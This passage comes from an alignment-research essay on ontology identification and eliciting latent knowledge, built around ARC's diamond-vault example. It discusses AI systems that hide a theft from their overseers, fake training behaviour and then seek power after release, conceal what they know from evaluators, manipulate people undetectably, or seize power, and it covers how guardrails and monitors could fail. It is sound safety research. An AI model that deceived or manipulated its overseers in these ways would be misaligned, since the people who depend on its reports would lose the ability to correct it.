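where π_human is what the person does and d_human is a "planner" that turns values into behaviour, mistakes included. Since U_AI = U_human∘τ, U_human is roughly U_AI∘τ⁻¹. (Several AI states may share a translation, but this causes no trouble if they have the same utility.) Someone can therefore define a new planner,

d′(U_AI) = d_human(U_AI∘τ⁻¹),

which predicts the same behaviour from values stated directly in the AI's terms. The translation has become part of the model of human error, so in this sense a good enough model of irrationality would be sufficient.

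Suppose the vault's owner gives the top rating of 1 to a video that hides a theft. At least three accounts fit her rating.

| Account of the rating | Value she really places on the hidden theft | Source of the rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She values the diamond's presence, and the translation is wrong | 0 | The map translates the theft as "diamond present" |
| She values the diamond's presence, and her planner is biased | 0 | A bias adds 1 when the picture is false |
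| She values whatever she rates highly | 1 | Her values alone |

An AI that accepted the third account would fake the picture. All of these accounts have the right types, so an argument about types could not rule them out, as one reader asked whether it might. A very wide range of values and planners can explain the same behaviour, so researchers need either a better understanding of how people plan or a better translation.

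The second account is as legitimate as the first, but it doesn't save any work. To correct for the bias, the AI has to identify, in its own ontology, the states in which the picture is false. The commenter who proposed the new planner accepted that this would probably take AI-assisted research on human thinking, and doubted that the two descriptions differed much in practice. They saw more promise in finding conditions under which people's behaviour is less irrational or more informative.

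Another commenter suggested skipping τ by defining how likely each human behaviour is given each possible U_AI. Bayes' rule would then turn observed behaviour directly into probabilities for values in the AI's terms. But psychology would probably provide those likelihoods only for values in human terms, so the developers would still need τ to convert them.

### Four answers that Jenner would accept

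Jenner does not claim that the type argument covers every design, or that the two-step designs are the most promising. The claim is that anyone who proposes a way to align AI should be able to say how it deals with ontology identification. Jenner would accept any of four answers:

1. The proposal includes an explicit solution to ELK, or something with the same structure.
2. A translation happens implicitly. Ideally, its designers can then analyse it as if it were an ELK proposal.
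3. The proposal avoids the problem, and its designers can say what the clever idea is.
4. Developers will use the AI only where the human simulator's translation is good enough, and ideally they say which tasks those are.

### AI systems that are already safe

*Red-teaming AI-safety concepts that rely on science metaphors* argues that safe AI doesn't need a translation, because some complex machine-learning models are already very safe even though they work in abstract spaces that nobody has translated. The post also compares AI with modern physics. A physicist who understands only classical mechanics can still use a laser, and most people benefit from technology whose physics they don't understand.

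Jenner objected that the same reasoning would count against any safety technique that nobody uses yet. Jenner also argued that present language models are harmless because of their lack of dangerous capabilities, "not their amazing alignment", so their safety is no evidence that more powerful systems will be safe. The comparison with lasers has a further weakness, because a laser's users can rely on someone who understands it to warn them of its dangers, whereas the vault's owner has only the AI.

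A review by the evaluation group METR provides some evidence about why current systems are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

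Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument on the models' alignment as well as their capabilities. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown was very unlikely. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that covert capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of being evaluated more common, than Anthropic believed. ELK is about cases like these, where a model might know something and not report it.

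The review is good support for Jenner's explanation, though Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

It is much weaker evidence that translation is the missing safeguard. Better safeguards for a low-risk system might come from monitoring it or restricting what it can do. The review also gives some support to the view that safety doesn't require ontology identification, because highly capable models apparently posed little risk of catastrophe although nobody had solved the problem. If safety does require a solution, it must do so only for models more capable than these.

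That level may not be far off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agrees that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research and development.

### Keeping to tasks that people can evaluate

The most direct way to avoid needing a better τ is to use AI only where people can see whether it has succeeded. For example, a person watching a simulated figure can tell whether it did a backflip. In such cases people's beliefs about success match the truth, so the human simulator's map is accurate on the question that matters.

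The restriction has to cover everything the AI can bring about, as well as the result people asked for. A company might check that a new factory makes good bicycles but be unable to check what else it makes. People could require plans they understand from beginning to end, instead of judging plans only by results. This would catch more harmful effects, but it would rule out any plan that worked for reasons people couldn't follow.

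Christiano and colleagues accept that not building systems like the vault's AI would avoid the risk. But they worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences may turn out to be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to do it anyway. A commenter on *Red-teaming AI-safety concepts that rely on science metaphors* proposed that research should stop, at least at first, at the limit of what people can understand with AI assistance. The post's author thought this promising if people could agree on it. This route could produce a safe AI without ontology identification, but it doesn't stop others from building a less restricted one, so the main obstacle to it is political and economic.

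### AI that accepts correction

A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and doesn't try to resist or manipulate them. Its developers don't need a full model of human values, so the type argument doesn't apply directly. Jenner was less sure about such designs but guessed that something similar still applied.

A commenter thought it applied much less because of the "basin of corrigibility", the idea that a roughly corrigible AI will help its operators find and fix its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible. Developers would then only need to build an AI that starts out roughly corrigible.

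The AI still needs some human concepts. It has to identify its operators and know the difference between informing and manipulating them. If it follows instructions, it has to take "guard the diamond" to refer to the actual diamond. Obeying a shutdown button is easier to specify because the button sends a physical signal, but an AI could always obey the button and still mislead the person who decides whether to press it.

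One mistranslation could also stop the correction that the basin depends on. Suppose the operators ask the AI to report anything that goes wrong, and it instead reports what they would conclude from the evidence they can see. It will report every fault they could have found themselves but no others, so they will never learn that its reports are unreliable, and the mistranslation will go uncorrected.

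Even so, translating a short list of concepts may be enough. Christiano and colleagues sketch a plan in which people, with AI assistance, score possible futures by whether humans are safe, still have their options open and can leave later decisions to future humans. They think the scorers would need only mundane, unambiguous facts. An AI built this way would need a reliable translation of "people" and "alive", but perhaps not of "justice". Corrigibility is therefore a plausible way to avoid translating human values in general, but it would still require translating some concepts.

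### Debate and readable reasoning

In debate and other methods that split up a task, the AIs translate for the judge. One AI might say that a plan keeps the diamond safe, and another might point to the step that replaces the camera's picture. The judge needs to understand only that step, without having to look inside either AI.

Debate rewards honesty if the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. It may not if the evidence for the theft is a pattern in a model that people don't understand, because breaking the argument into smaller pieces would still leave it in unfamiliar terms. This is why Christiano and colleagues think such methods leave ontology mismatch unsolved. A debater may also deliberately make a flaw in its argument hard to find. In June 2025, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute published work on a form of debate intended to prevent this.

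The problem can also reappear inside a single step. Suppose an assistant forecasts the video using a network trained only to forecast accurately. The people who rely on the forecast again need to know what the network has inferred about the diamond. Splitting up the task helps most if people can follow the work in every step.

Readable reasoning is another way to avoid looking inside the AI. If a language model plans in written English, its overseers can read the plan. This should be most useful for tasks that the model can't complete without writing notes, since the notes must then contain information that it uses.

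But the model still chooses the words. Christiano and colleagues feared that as models became less comprehensible, it would become harder to tell whether they were using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. For example, "The diamond is still in the room" could be either. Written reasoning is still worth reading, but overseers can't assume that it is complete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model can show signs of knowing that it is in a test without ever mentioning it.

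### World models built in human terms

Developers could also try to give the AI a world model that contains human concepts from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of each answer to a question. The training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the right probabilities.

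The system could act as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit, such as 1 per cent. To keep the system from influencing events through its forecasts, the developers could ask it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

Bengio and colleagues want it to explain human behaviour rather than imitate people, which removes one reason for it to become a human simulator. If the owner says that the diamond is safe, it has to explain why she said so, and one possible explanation is that she saw a false picture. But the guardrail also needs the right concept of harm. If its variable for "theft" stands only for thefts that somebody notices, it would assign a plan for a hidden theft a near-zero probability of theft. More computing power would only make that estimate more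 precise, because the training objective can determine a statement's probability only once the statement's meaning is fixed.

Bengio and colleagues expect that the system's theories will tend to be interpretable, like those of human science, and they discuss ELK as a challenge for the design. They are more likely to be right if AIs converge on natural abstractions. The comparison with science alone is not very reassuring, because scientists wrote their theories for other people to understand.

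*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs in which the AI's own concepts may not matter. Each design has a world model of the AI's environment, a safety specification that states what must hold, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For a lift, the specification might be that the doors never open between floors, and engineers could write a model of everything that affects this. The controller could then represent the lift in any way, provided the verifier could check its behaviour. A narrow system like this does not need ontology identification.

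An AGI would need a much larger model. Under the framework, the model has to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, overestimating such effects where feasible, but it doesn't have to be a complete model of the world. If the specification is that the diamond stays in the vault, the relevant effects might include those of a flaw in the camera's transistors that no human has discovered. People writing a model would leave that flaw out. Learning the model from data might capture it, but then somebody would have to identify which part of the learned model represents the diamond.

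*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes combining the two. The agent would learn a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier could analyse. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable abstraction error. The abstraction does much the same job as τ, and being able to measure its error is an advantage. But symbols can match a model's structure and still have the wrong labels, like the map that swapped "on" and "off" for a lamp the agent couldn't see. People would still need some way to check that the symbol labelled "diamond" referred to the diamond.

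### Leaving the problem to simulated people

A commenter on Jenner's argument suggested training an AI to simulate people and having the simulated people solve ontology identification. These simulations would have to reproduce how people think and work, whereas ARC's human simulator only reports what a person would believe. A simulated team might do decades of research in much less time.

Imitation is attractive here because it is what the developers want, so they could train the system on what people say and do. But they would have to make sure that it was really simulating people. A simulation of a hostile AI pretending to be human might behave identically in training, just as the two reporters do. The commenter accepted that ruling this out might require solving some specific ontology identification problems, but thought these might be easier than the general one.

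Even a faithful simulation might drift from human behaviour over decades of isolated work, since no human has left records of such a life. The simulated researchers might also fail. This route postpones the general problem and replaces it with a narrower one, so it helps only if the narrower problem is much easier.

### Two hopes for doing without a general solution

Christiano and colleagues thought that people who were optimistic about alignment implicitly held one of two beliefs. The first is that ELK will be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs. A reporter trained on easy questions might also answer hard ones honestly, or interpretability might succeed, and the ontology mismatches that worried ARC would never come up.

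The other belief is that ELK will be a serious problem for superintelligent AIs, but that people can get by with weaker ones. They would train these with debate and similar methods, and perhaps use interpretability to reduce the risk of deception. The weaker AIs would then help make the world safer, for example by solving alignment.

They had not spoken to anyone who both expected ELK to be a real problem and was content never to solve it. In their example, leaving it unsolved would mean trusting AIs to build a complicated factory in Tanzania when nobody could tell whether the factory was making drones to kill everyone.

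If the first hope is right, ordinary training or existing tools provide an accurate translation without anyone needing a general theory. The success of probes on familiar concepts is only mildly encouraging, since a human simulator would usually have done equally well on them.

The second hope is compatible with the type argument. Superintelligent AIs might need an accurate τ without human researchers ever having to find it. The researchers would need an AI that is good enough at alignment research while people can still check its work. It is hard to know whether this period will last long enough, since a subtly wrong solution to ontology identification could look right to reviewers. Christiano's reasons for returning to ARC imply that he expects existing methods to last until AI is broadly superhuman, but thinks the risk that they won't is large enough to justify working on an alternative.

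## What a correct translation would leave unsolved

If the research succeeds, the SmartVault's owner can learn from the reporter whatever the predictor has inferred about the diamond. She can then reject any plan that hides a theft, however convincing the video. Christiano and colleagues think answers like these could do much to make even a very powerful AI safe. Their argument assumes a solution to the whole of ELK, including learned optimization, so it may overstate what ontology identification alone could achieve.

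### Why simple questions might be enough

ARC calls its restriction to clear, familiar questions "narrow elicitation". In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, ARC explains that the state of the world must always determine the answer to such a question, even if people can't infer it from anything they observe.

Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough because keeping people safe is similar to guarding the diamond. If AI keeps people alive and well and gives them time to become wiser, they can put off the hard questions about what they want. Borderline cases also matter less than they seem to, because if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

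The overseers mainly need to know why the people in a forecast video look safe. The ordinary explanation is that they are living normal lives and the cameras are working. But the camera could be pointing at a moving picture, the people could be actors, or tiny computers could be controlling their neurons. These scenes would look normal only because someone had worked to make them look that way. The AI doesn't have to describe that work, but it must not give the ordinary explanation when it is false. The table adapts some of ARC's examples.

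| What happened | What people would assume | May the AI agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob picks 7 as a random number because tiny machines influenced his neurons | It was chance | Yes |
| Bob says that the capital of France is Paris because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts | He learned it at school | No |
| Someone replaced a chair with an identical one | It is the same chair, and nothing has happened to it | No |
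| Ten guests catch flu at a party, in a society that blames flu on miasma (bad air) | There was miasma | Yes |
| Someone poisoned the ten guests | There was miasma | No |

The flu example shows how modest the aim is, since the AI doesn't have to teach anyone about viruses. The first example shows the drawback. Bob's brain is full of machines that could control him, and the AI may leave them out as long as they only affect things that people attribute to chance.

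### From answers to a goal

In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, Christiano describes the basic use of these answers. ARC hopes to train an AI to propose actions that people like, which is just RLHF if those people know everything the AI knows. When they don't, ELK gives them the facts they need to judge the action.

The ELK report illustrates its longer plan with an AI called Cakey. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes that people score from 1 to 10. Cakey eventually becomes clever enough to seize power and force everyone to give it tens forever. The plan is to avoid training Cakey but still obtain the knowledge it would have gained.

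1. People and their AI assistants use imitative generalization to search for instructions that would let them bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". ELK finds what in the simulation corresponds to human concepts such as "people" and "alive".
3. The assisted people use the simulation and this correspondence to score possible futures by how safe people are and how free they remain to decide things later.
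4. A reward model learns to predict these scores, and a new AI trains on it.

Christiano and colleagues looked at many of the more obvious difficulties with the other steps and concluded that much of the plan's difficulty was in the second step. They called the ideas rough and expected them to change.

The third step requires people to score futures that they can't fully understand. ARC's answer is a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying a goal by describing a procedure for working it out. Suppose the vault's owner compares two versions of herself tomorrow, one for each of two actions the AI could take. She learns that the second version missed a meal, so she would rather leave later decisions to the first. From all the possible people in all the futures that the AI is considering, she picks her favourite, H₁. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick, and continues the chain:

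owner → H₁ → H₂ → H₃ → … → H_limit.

It then takes the action it predicts H_limit would like most. Each person in the chain judges only a short step, but later people may understand matters the owner can't, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value.

No AI could predict the opinions of distant people in detail, but Christiano and colleagues think it would only need to keep people safe and gain resources and influence for them to use once they had made up their minds. The researchers hope a safe AI could plan for this with the same kind of reasoning as an AI that wanted power for itself, which would also have to plan through a long series of successors.

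The procedure depends on four further assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence.
- People accept an AI that looks after their basic needs and mostly waits for later generations to decide what is good.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

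A translation can't guarantee any of these. The second and fourth are about people, and the first is about what a powerful AI can do without causing harm. Small errors in the owner's choices could also add up along the chain and lead to a terrible outcome. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because the choices they make today affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison isn't exact, because in ordinary life nobody searches through a vast number of possible successors for the one a person would like best. Such a search is good at finding candidates whose faults the person would miss.

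### Pointing the AI's own search at a concept

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a more direct use for a translation, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". A satnav can find a route to any address, so redirecting it only requires entering a new address. If an AI's planning works similarly, researchers could find its concept of the goal they want, find the process that searches for plans, and rewire that process to aim at the concept.

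The method would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the goal themselves instead of hoping that training had produced it. But besides a correct translation, it requires that the AI contain a search process that works for many different goals, and that researchers be able to find it. As evidence that such processes exist, Wentworth mentions a colleague who could plan for each new task as it came up, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting a website's moderation policies.

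Some commenters doubted that efficient AIs would be so flexible. A chess program saves a lot of computation by using rules of thumb that apply only to winning. If its goal changed to having as many pawns as possible, its tables of winning endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that an AI can generate rules of thumb for new goals. For example, it can estimate the distance to any exit in a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. One critic eventually accepted that a trained network could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

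The goal also has to be accurate wherever the AI might go. *The Plan* (2023) gives a useful bound. Let U be what people want and V the goal that researchers install, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every outcome. If b is the best outcome according to U and c is the one the AI picks because it has the highest V, then

U(c) ≥ V(c) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

If ε is 0.01, the AI's choice is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. But this bound requires V to be close to U for every outcome. The number of nails a Soviet factory produced was a good measure only while the factory made ordinary nails. When it had to produce as many nails as possible, it made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks.

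Wentworth doesn't consider retargeting safe enough for a superintelligence. People would still have to choose the right goal, and a slightly wrong one could be fatal. They would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting while it was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned AI from developing first. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than "human values".

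### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Retargeting is necessary only if an AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made at least part of this problem easier. He was responding to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

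Barnett distinguishes three achievements: an AI understanding human values, people having an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is, and an AI caring about maximising that function. He accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but argues that MIRI used to treat both the second and third achievements as hard. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far away from a burning building, and the genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what users meant. Barnett expected that people would be able to ask one of its successors whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He argues that MIRI should therefore conclude that alignment is easier than it thought, even though having such a function doesn't make an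 AI care about maximising it.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting something into its preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes made this harder because there was more to get in.

A commenter suggested that language models make the message short again, because a program could tell the AI to ask GPT what is good. Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and that nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Others thought the analogy unfair because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model built into the AI could share the AI's whole understanding of a plan.

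Barnett's point holds for U_human, the function that values outcomes in human terms. GPT-4 could tell the vault's owner that a theft would be bad, but someone would have to tell it that one had happened. An Arbital page that Barnett quotes describes the ideal as a function that takes a purely physical description of the universe and returns the universe's value. GPT-4 takes a description in words, so developers would still need the translation map τ to get U_AI from it. Even if they had U_AI, the AI might not pursue it.

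It isn't clear how anyone would measure whether an AI cares about human preferences. One commenter asked how critics knew that GPT-4 only predicted these preferences and didn't have them. Another thought that language models already cared about people's preferences in a sense, but questioned whether a much more powerful AI would do so robustly, including in new situations and under strong pressure to optimise. The addition experiment by Harris and colleagues suggests that training can leave a gap between what a model has learned and what it does.

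A correct translation would help with this problem without solving it. The owner doesn't need to know what the AI wants if it tells her that a plan hides a theft and waits for her decision. She loses that protection once the AI acts by itself. Christiano and colleagues accept that the last step of their plan could fail in this way even if people carried it out perfectly, because the new AI could learn to behave well in training and then seek power after its release. They hope that the techniques that solved ELK would also apply here, since both problems require training to favour an honest system over another with the same loss. That hope is reasonable, but a solution to ELK that worked only for reporters might not carry over.

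### Soares's criticism of plans built on ELK

In 2022 Soares criticised a plan of this kind developed by Ryan Greenblatt, which Soares understood to be heavily inspired by Christiano. The plan starts from an imagined case in which developers have a perfect measure of good behaviour, and a devil who can always find the situation in which the AI behaves worst. They could then train away each fault the devil found. Real developers have neither, so they would use ELK as a substitute and correct the AI as soon as it has any knowledge that it is misbehaving.

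Soares thought ELK was the wrong problem to work on. He doubted that anyone could elicit an AI's knowledge well enough as its abilities grew. If they could, he would suspect that the system doing the eliciting contained dangerous machinery of its own. His other objections would apply even if ELK worked. The AI might be able to tell training from real use, because the evidence it would see after its release is hard to fake. It might also gain new abilities by some means other than gradient descent, just as people became far more capable through science and culture without much change in their genes. He expected these abilities to carry over to new situations better than the AI's good behaviour would.

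His conclusion follows only if developers have to rely on what training instilled. If the reporter still works in new situations, people could use it to check the AI's plans there too. Soares and Greenblatt discussed a list of conditions under which plans of this kind would offer little hope, such as an AI making large gains without more gradient descent. Christiano didn't agree that the conclusion followed. One respondent agreed that the conditions would make this plan much less likely to work, but still considered work on parts of it "quite a good bet".

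A different problem, raised by a commenter, is that training against deception that an AI knows about produces, at best, an AI that never knowingly deceives people. It might still deceive them unknowingly, for instance through a habit that happens to leave false impressions. ELK can't reveal a fact that the AI doesn't know. The AI couldn't deliberately use that fact to plan a takeover, but it could still do serious harm by accident.

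Christiano replied that ARC hoped to use ELK to choose actions that kept people safe and preserved their options. He admitted that he could foresee two or three big difficulties with this approach, but thought the plan was more likely to fail at an earlier step.

### False translations and the limits of human judgement

*Red-teaming AI-safety concepts that rely on science metaphors* gives two reasons why a translation might not make an AI safe. The first is that an AI could learn a human-friendly account that misrepresents its inner world and so leads people to the wrong actions. Such an account, of which the human simulator is an example, is by definition not a correct translation. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that people have found a correct translation, but it doesn't show that a correct one would be insufficient.

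Even a correct translation conveys only what the predictor has inferred, which may be wrong. If a separate system chooses the plans, the predictor may also have failed to infer what those plans are meant to achieve. Developers could reduce this second risk by having one network both predict and plan, with the reporter reading the computation that the two tasks share.

The post's second reason is that people may be unable to judge an AI's actions, however much it tells them. Few people understand general relativity or how a cell works, and the post compares judging a superintelligence's plans to "playing chess with a god". A beginner can see where every piece stands and still not see that she will lose in twelve moves. This objection does apply to a correct translation, because people can receive true answers without being able to see what follows from them.

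How much human limits matter depends on the kind of harm. The owner can ask whether people will be alive in fifty years if the AI carries out a plan, without understanding the plan itself. That question is narrow and has a definite answer, and the AI does the forecasting. Human limits are much more serious when a plan does harm that people couldn't recognise even if the AI told them every fact they could understand. ARC would leave such matters to wiser people later in the chain, but they couldn't undo an irreversible act, such as wiping out an alien form of life before anyone could tell whether it had moral value.

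### Manipulation that nobody can recognise

Narrow elicitation also can't distinguish chance from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. In one of ARC's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible in the world shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, that person decides paperclips are wonderful. Nothing in between looks wrong, so a goal that relies on the person's later opinions would favour paperclips.

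Christiano and colleagues would deal with this by looking at the other advertisements the person might have seen. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements in total, including the marketer's, all equally harmless as far as the person can tell. After seeing any of the other 999, the person's future self would value a world full of paperclips at 0, and after seeing the marketer's choice, at 1. An AI that averages over all these future selves values that world at only 0.001. The AI doesn't need to know how the manipulation works, because a successful manipulator has to produce an unusual result.

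The same averaging goes wrong when the unusual result is the healthy one. Suppose people can't tell 1,000 slightly different atmospheres apart, but all except the normal one slowly drive them mad. The average then mostly reflects the opinions of people who have gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI and its overseers to reason explicitly about changes like this, even if nobody understood why a different atmosphere caused madness.

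The AI might also find it easier to make its future judges easy to please than to do what they want. To prevent this, ARC would have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI couldn't raise a future's score by manipulating the people in it.

These defences require the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if it, or someone trying to manipulate people, had acted differently. A correct translation of its beliefs about what will happen may not include those answers. ARC calls its approach a best guess and expects that such questions may remain an open problem even after narrow ELK is solved.

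The ELK report deliberately leaves out several problems, including how to specify these hypothetical cases, which ARC's plan would need to solve. The others include the complexity and inconsistency of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility", milder kinds of optimisation, and the design of an AI that can reason well about philosophy. Christiano and colleagues think that some of these will come up during work on ELK, and that they will be easier to solve once researchers know exactly what they need from a solution. This is sensible advice about what to work on first, but the problems would still have to be solved.

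### Who decides what the AI is for

A correct translation makes an AI's answers or goals refer to the right things, whoever asks the questions or sets the goals. The translation that lets the vault's owner protect the diamond would work equally well for a thief who controlled the AI.

Even an AI that faithfully served everyone could cause harm. A reader asked Christiano about people who truly want to hurt others to get ahead and who each have an AI to help them. Christiano answered that ARC's work could not replace people deciding what they value and how they want to change. He would be happy if AI gave them the time and safety to do so. He also wanted people to choose when and how AI took part, without having to deploy it to stay competitive.

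## How to judge whether the research is worth doing

Ontology identification can be worth working on even if AGI could be safe without it and a solution wouldn't guarantee safety. Jenner accepts both points because few things are necessary or sufficient for safety, and asks instead whether the research is useful.

Some invented numbers show how it could be. Suppose AGI has a 0.5 chance of being safe if someone solves ontology identification and a 0.3 chance if nobody does. Further research would raise the chance of a solution from 0.1 to 0.2. The overall chance of safety is then

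0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32 without the research, and

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 with it.

The research adds 0.02. AGI can still turn out safe without a solution, and it fails half the time with one.

The gain is the product of two differences, (0.2 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.3), so it is small if either difference is small. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a correct translation, without and with the research | Chance of safety, without and with a correct translation | Gain |
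|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary training will probably produce a correct translation anyway | 0.9 and 0.92 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Other safeguards work almost as well | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.48 and 0.5 | 0.002 |
| The problem is too hard for the time left | 0.1 and 0.11 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.002 |

The calculation leaves out partial successes, side effects and other work the same researchers could do. In the starting example, the research would lose half its value if it also sped up dangerous AI and so reduced the chance of safety by 0.01. If the same researchers could add 0.03 to the chance of safety by improving the monitoring of AI systems, they should do that instead.

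In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes an estimate of this kind for ARC's current work on explaining networks. He guesses that the next few years of this work will cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He considers this an exceptional opportunity, arguing that if every project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall a great deal.

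Nobody can measure these numbers directly, so researchers look for other signs that a problem is worth their time.

### Finding gaps in other plans

Thinking about ontology identification can expose problems in plans that seem complete. Jenner used to believe that very good models of human irrationality, based on cognitive science, would be hard to build but could at least solve outer alignment. Jenner is now very sceptical of this plan because it would also need a translation, and anyone who had one should probably use it for ELK instead of modelling irrationality.

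Jenner also finds that the idea connects problems that had seemed quite different, such as giving people the facts they need to compare an AI's plans, locating an AI's concept of human values, and checking the interpretation of a neuron. But Jenner doesn't think it is the best approach to every one of them, and says someone who cared only about deception might start with a different approach.

Studying ontology identification helps expose gaps in alignment proposals, but most of that benefit comes from knowing about the problem. A researcher who understands Jenner's argument can ask how a new proposal would translate between the AI's concepts and ours. That is a good reason for people who design alignment schemes to learn about ontology identification, but a weaker reason to spend years trying to solve it.

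The connection between problems matters more for research, provided that progress on one helps with the others. The evidence that it does is mixed so far. For example, activation oracles could recover a model's secret word, but they couldn't reliably detect when a model had changed its answer to please a user.

### Could the problem be real but not worth thinking about?

An obstacle can apply to every AI design without being useful to study. A commenter compared ontology identification to the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, according to which no learning algorithm predicts better than any other on average over all possible data. Every successful algorithm has to get around this, but engineers can ignore it because most possible data are random noise and the data they care about are not. Rice's theorem implies that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will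 ever delete a file, but programmers still check particular programs all the time.

Jenner replied that ontology identification could turn out like the no-free-lunch theorems if ordinary training produced the direct translator by default, but that it would be "very scary to rely on that without better arguments". Nobody worries much about the theorems because learning algorithms have worked well in many real cases. Jenner didn't think there was similar evidence about translation, but accepted that "it will be easy, and here is why" would be a valid answer.

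Probe experiments now provide some evidence of that kind, though a human simulator would have passed most of them. Unlike the theorems, ontology identification also predicts a particular failure that researchers can test for.

Much other work depends on the answer. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting models to improve their output, while only one to ten work on natural abstractions. Iterative alignment assumes that models learn a broadly human ontology. If a few more people could find out where that assumption fails, their work would be valuable even if the assumption usually held.

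Even if translation came by default, we would still need to work out how to use it. In *The Plan*, Wentworth expects AIs to learn human concepts, but he gives only about a 10 per cent chance that the obvious kind of training, rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear, would make them pursue the right ones.

### A problem that blocks many plans at once

Wentworth chooses problems that block many different plans. He imagines trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, before anyone knew which design would work. He would make sure he could build prototypes quickly from unusual materials, and he would look for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them, because these abilities would help with almost any design. He argues that a problem that blocks many of the plans people have thought of will probably also block plans they haven't thought of, including the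 one that eventually plays out.

He thinks that understanding abstraction is such a problem. Interpretability researchers need it to identify the units in which a network represents things. A theory of agents needs it too. To define something that copies itself, such as a bacterium, researchers have to say what counts as a copy when no two bacteria have exactly the same atoms. A person may want a tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is, so a theory of human goals has to connect the person's idea of the tree to the actual tree.

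This test's weak point is its list of plans. Wentworth leaves out several popular approaches because he expects them to fail for other reasons. Someone with more faith in restricting AI to tasks that people can check, or in having AIs debate each other, would conclude that the problem of abstraction blocks a smaller share of the plans worth counting.

A problem can also block every plan and still be too hard to solve. At the end of 2025, Wentworth wrote in *The Plan* that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous starting point so far. Wentworth's test is therefore better evidence of how much a solution would help than of whether more research would find one.

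He uses another analogy to answer people who would prefer to experiment. Engineers in 1600 who wanted a tower a mile high would have done better to study materials and the forces in beams than to build a series of slightly taller towers. They would have put the tower together only near the end. The analogy supports theory in general, but those engineers could test a beam by loading it until it broke, and research on translation has fewer tests like that.

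### Testing ideas on paper

ARC's case for worst-case theory relied partly on speed. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that they could test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. For example, they could work out that a penalty for complexity could favour the human simulator without training a network. They could also study failures that the models of the time were too weak to show. They feared that experiments might become easy only shortly before people urgently needed the results.

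Research on ontology identification could help even if it never produces a worst-case solution. Knowing where a method could fail would help experimenters decide what to measure, and developers would have other methods ready if their usual ones stopped working. Theory could also help researchers judge how far to trust methods such as debate. Some of this has happened, for instance in experiments with quirky models and measurement tampering.

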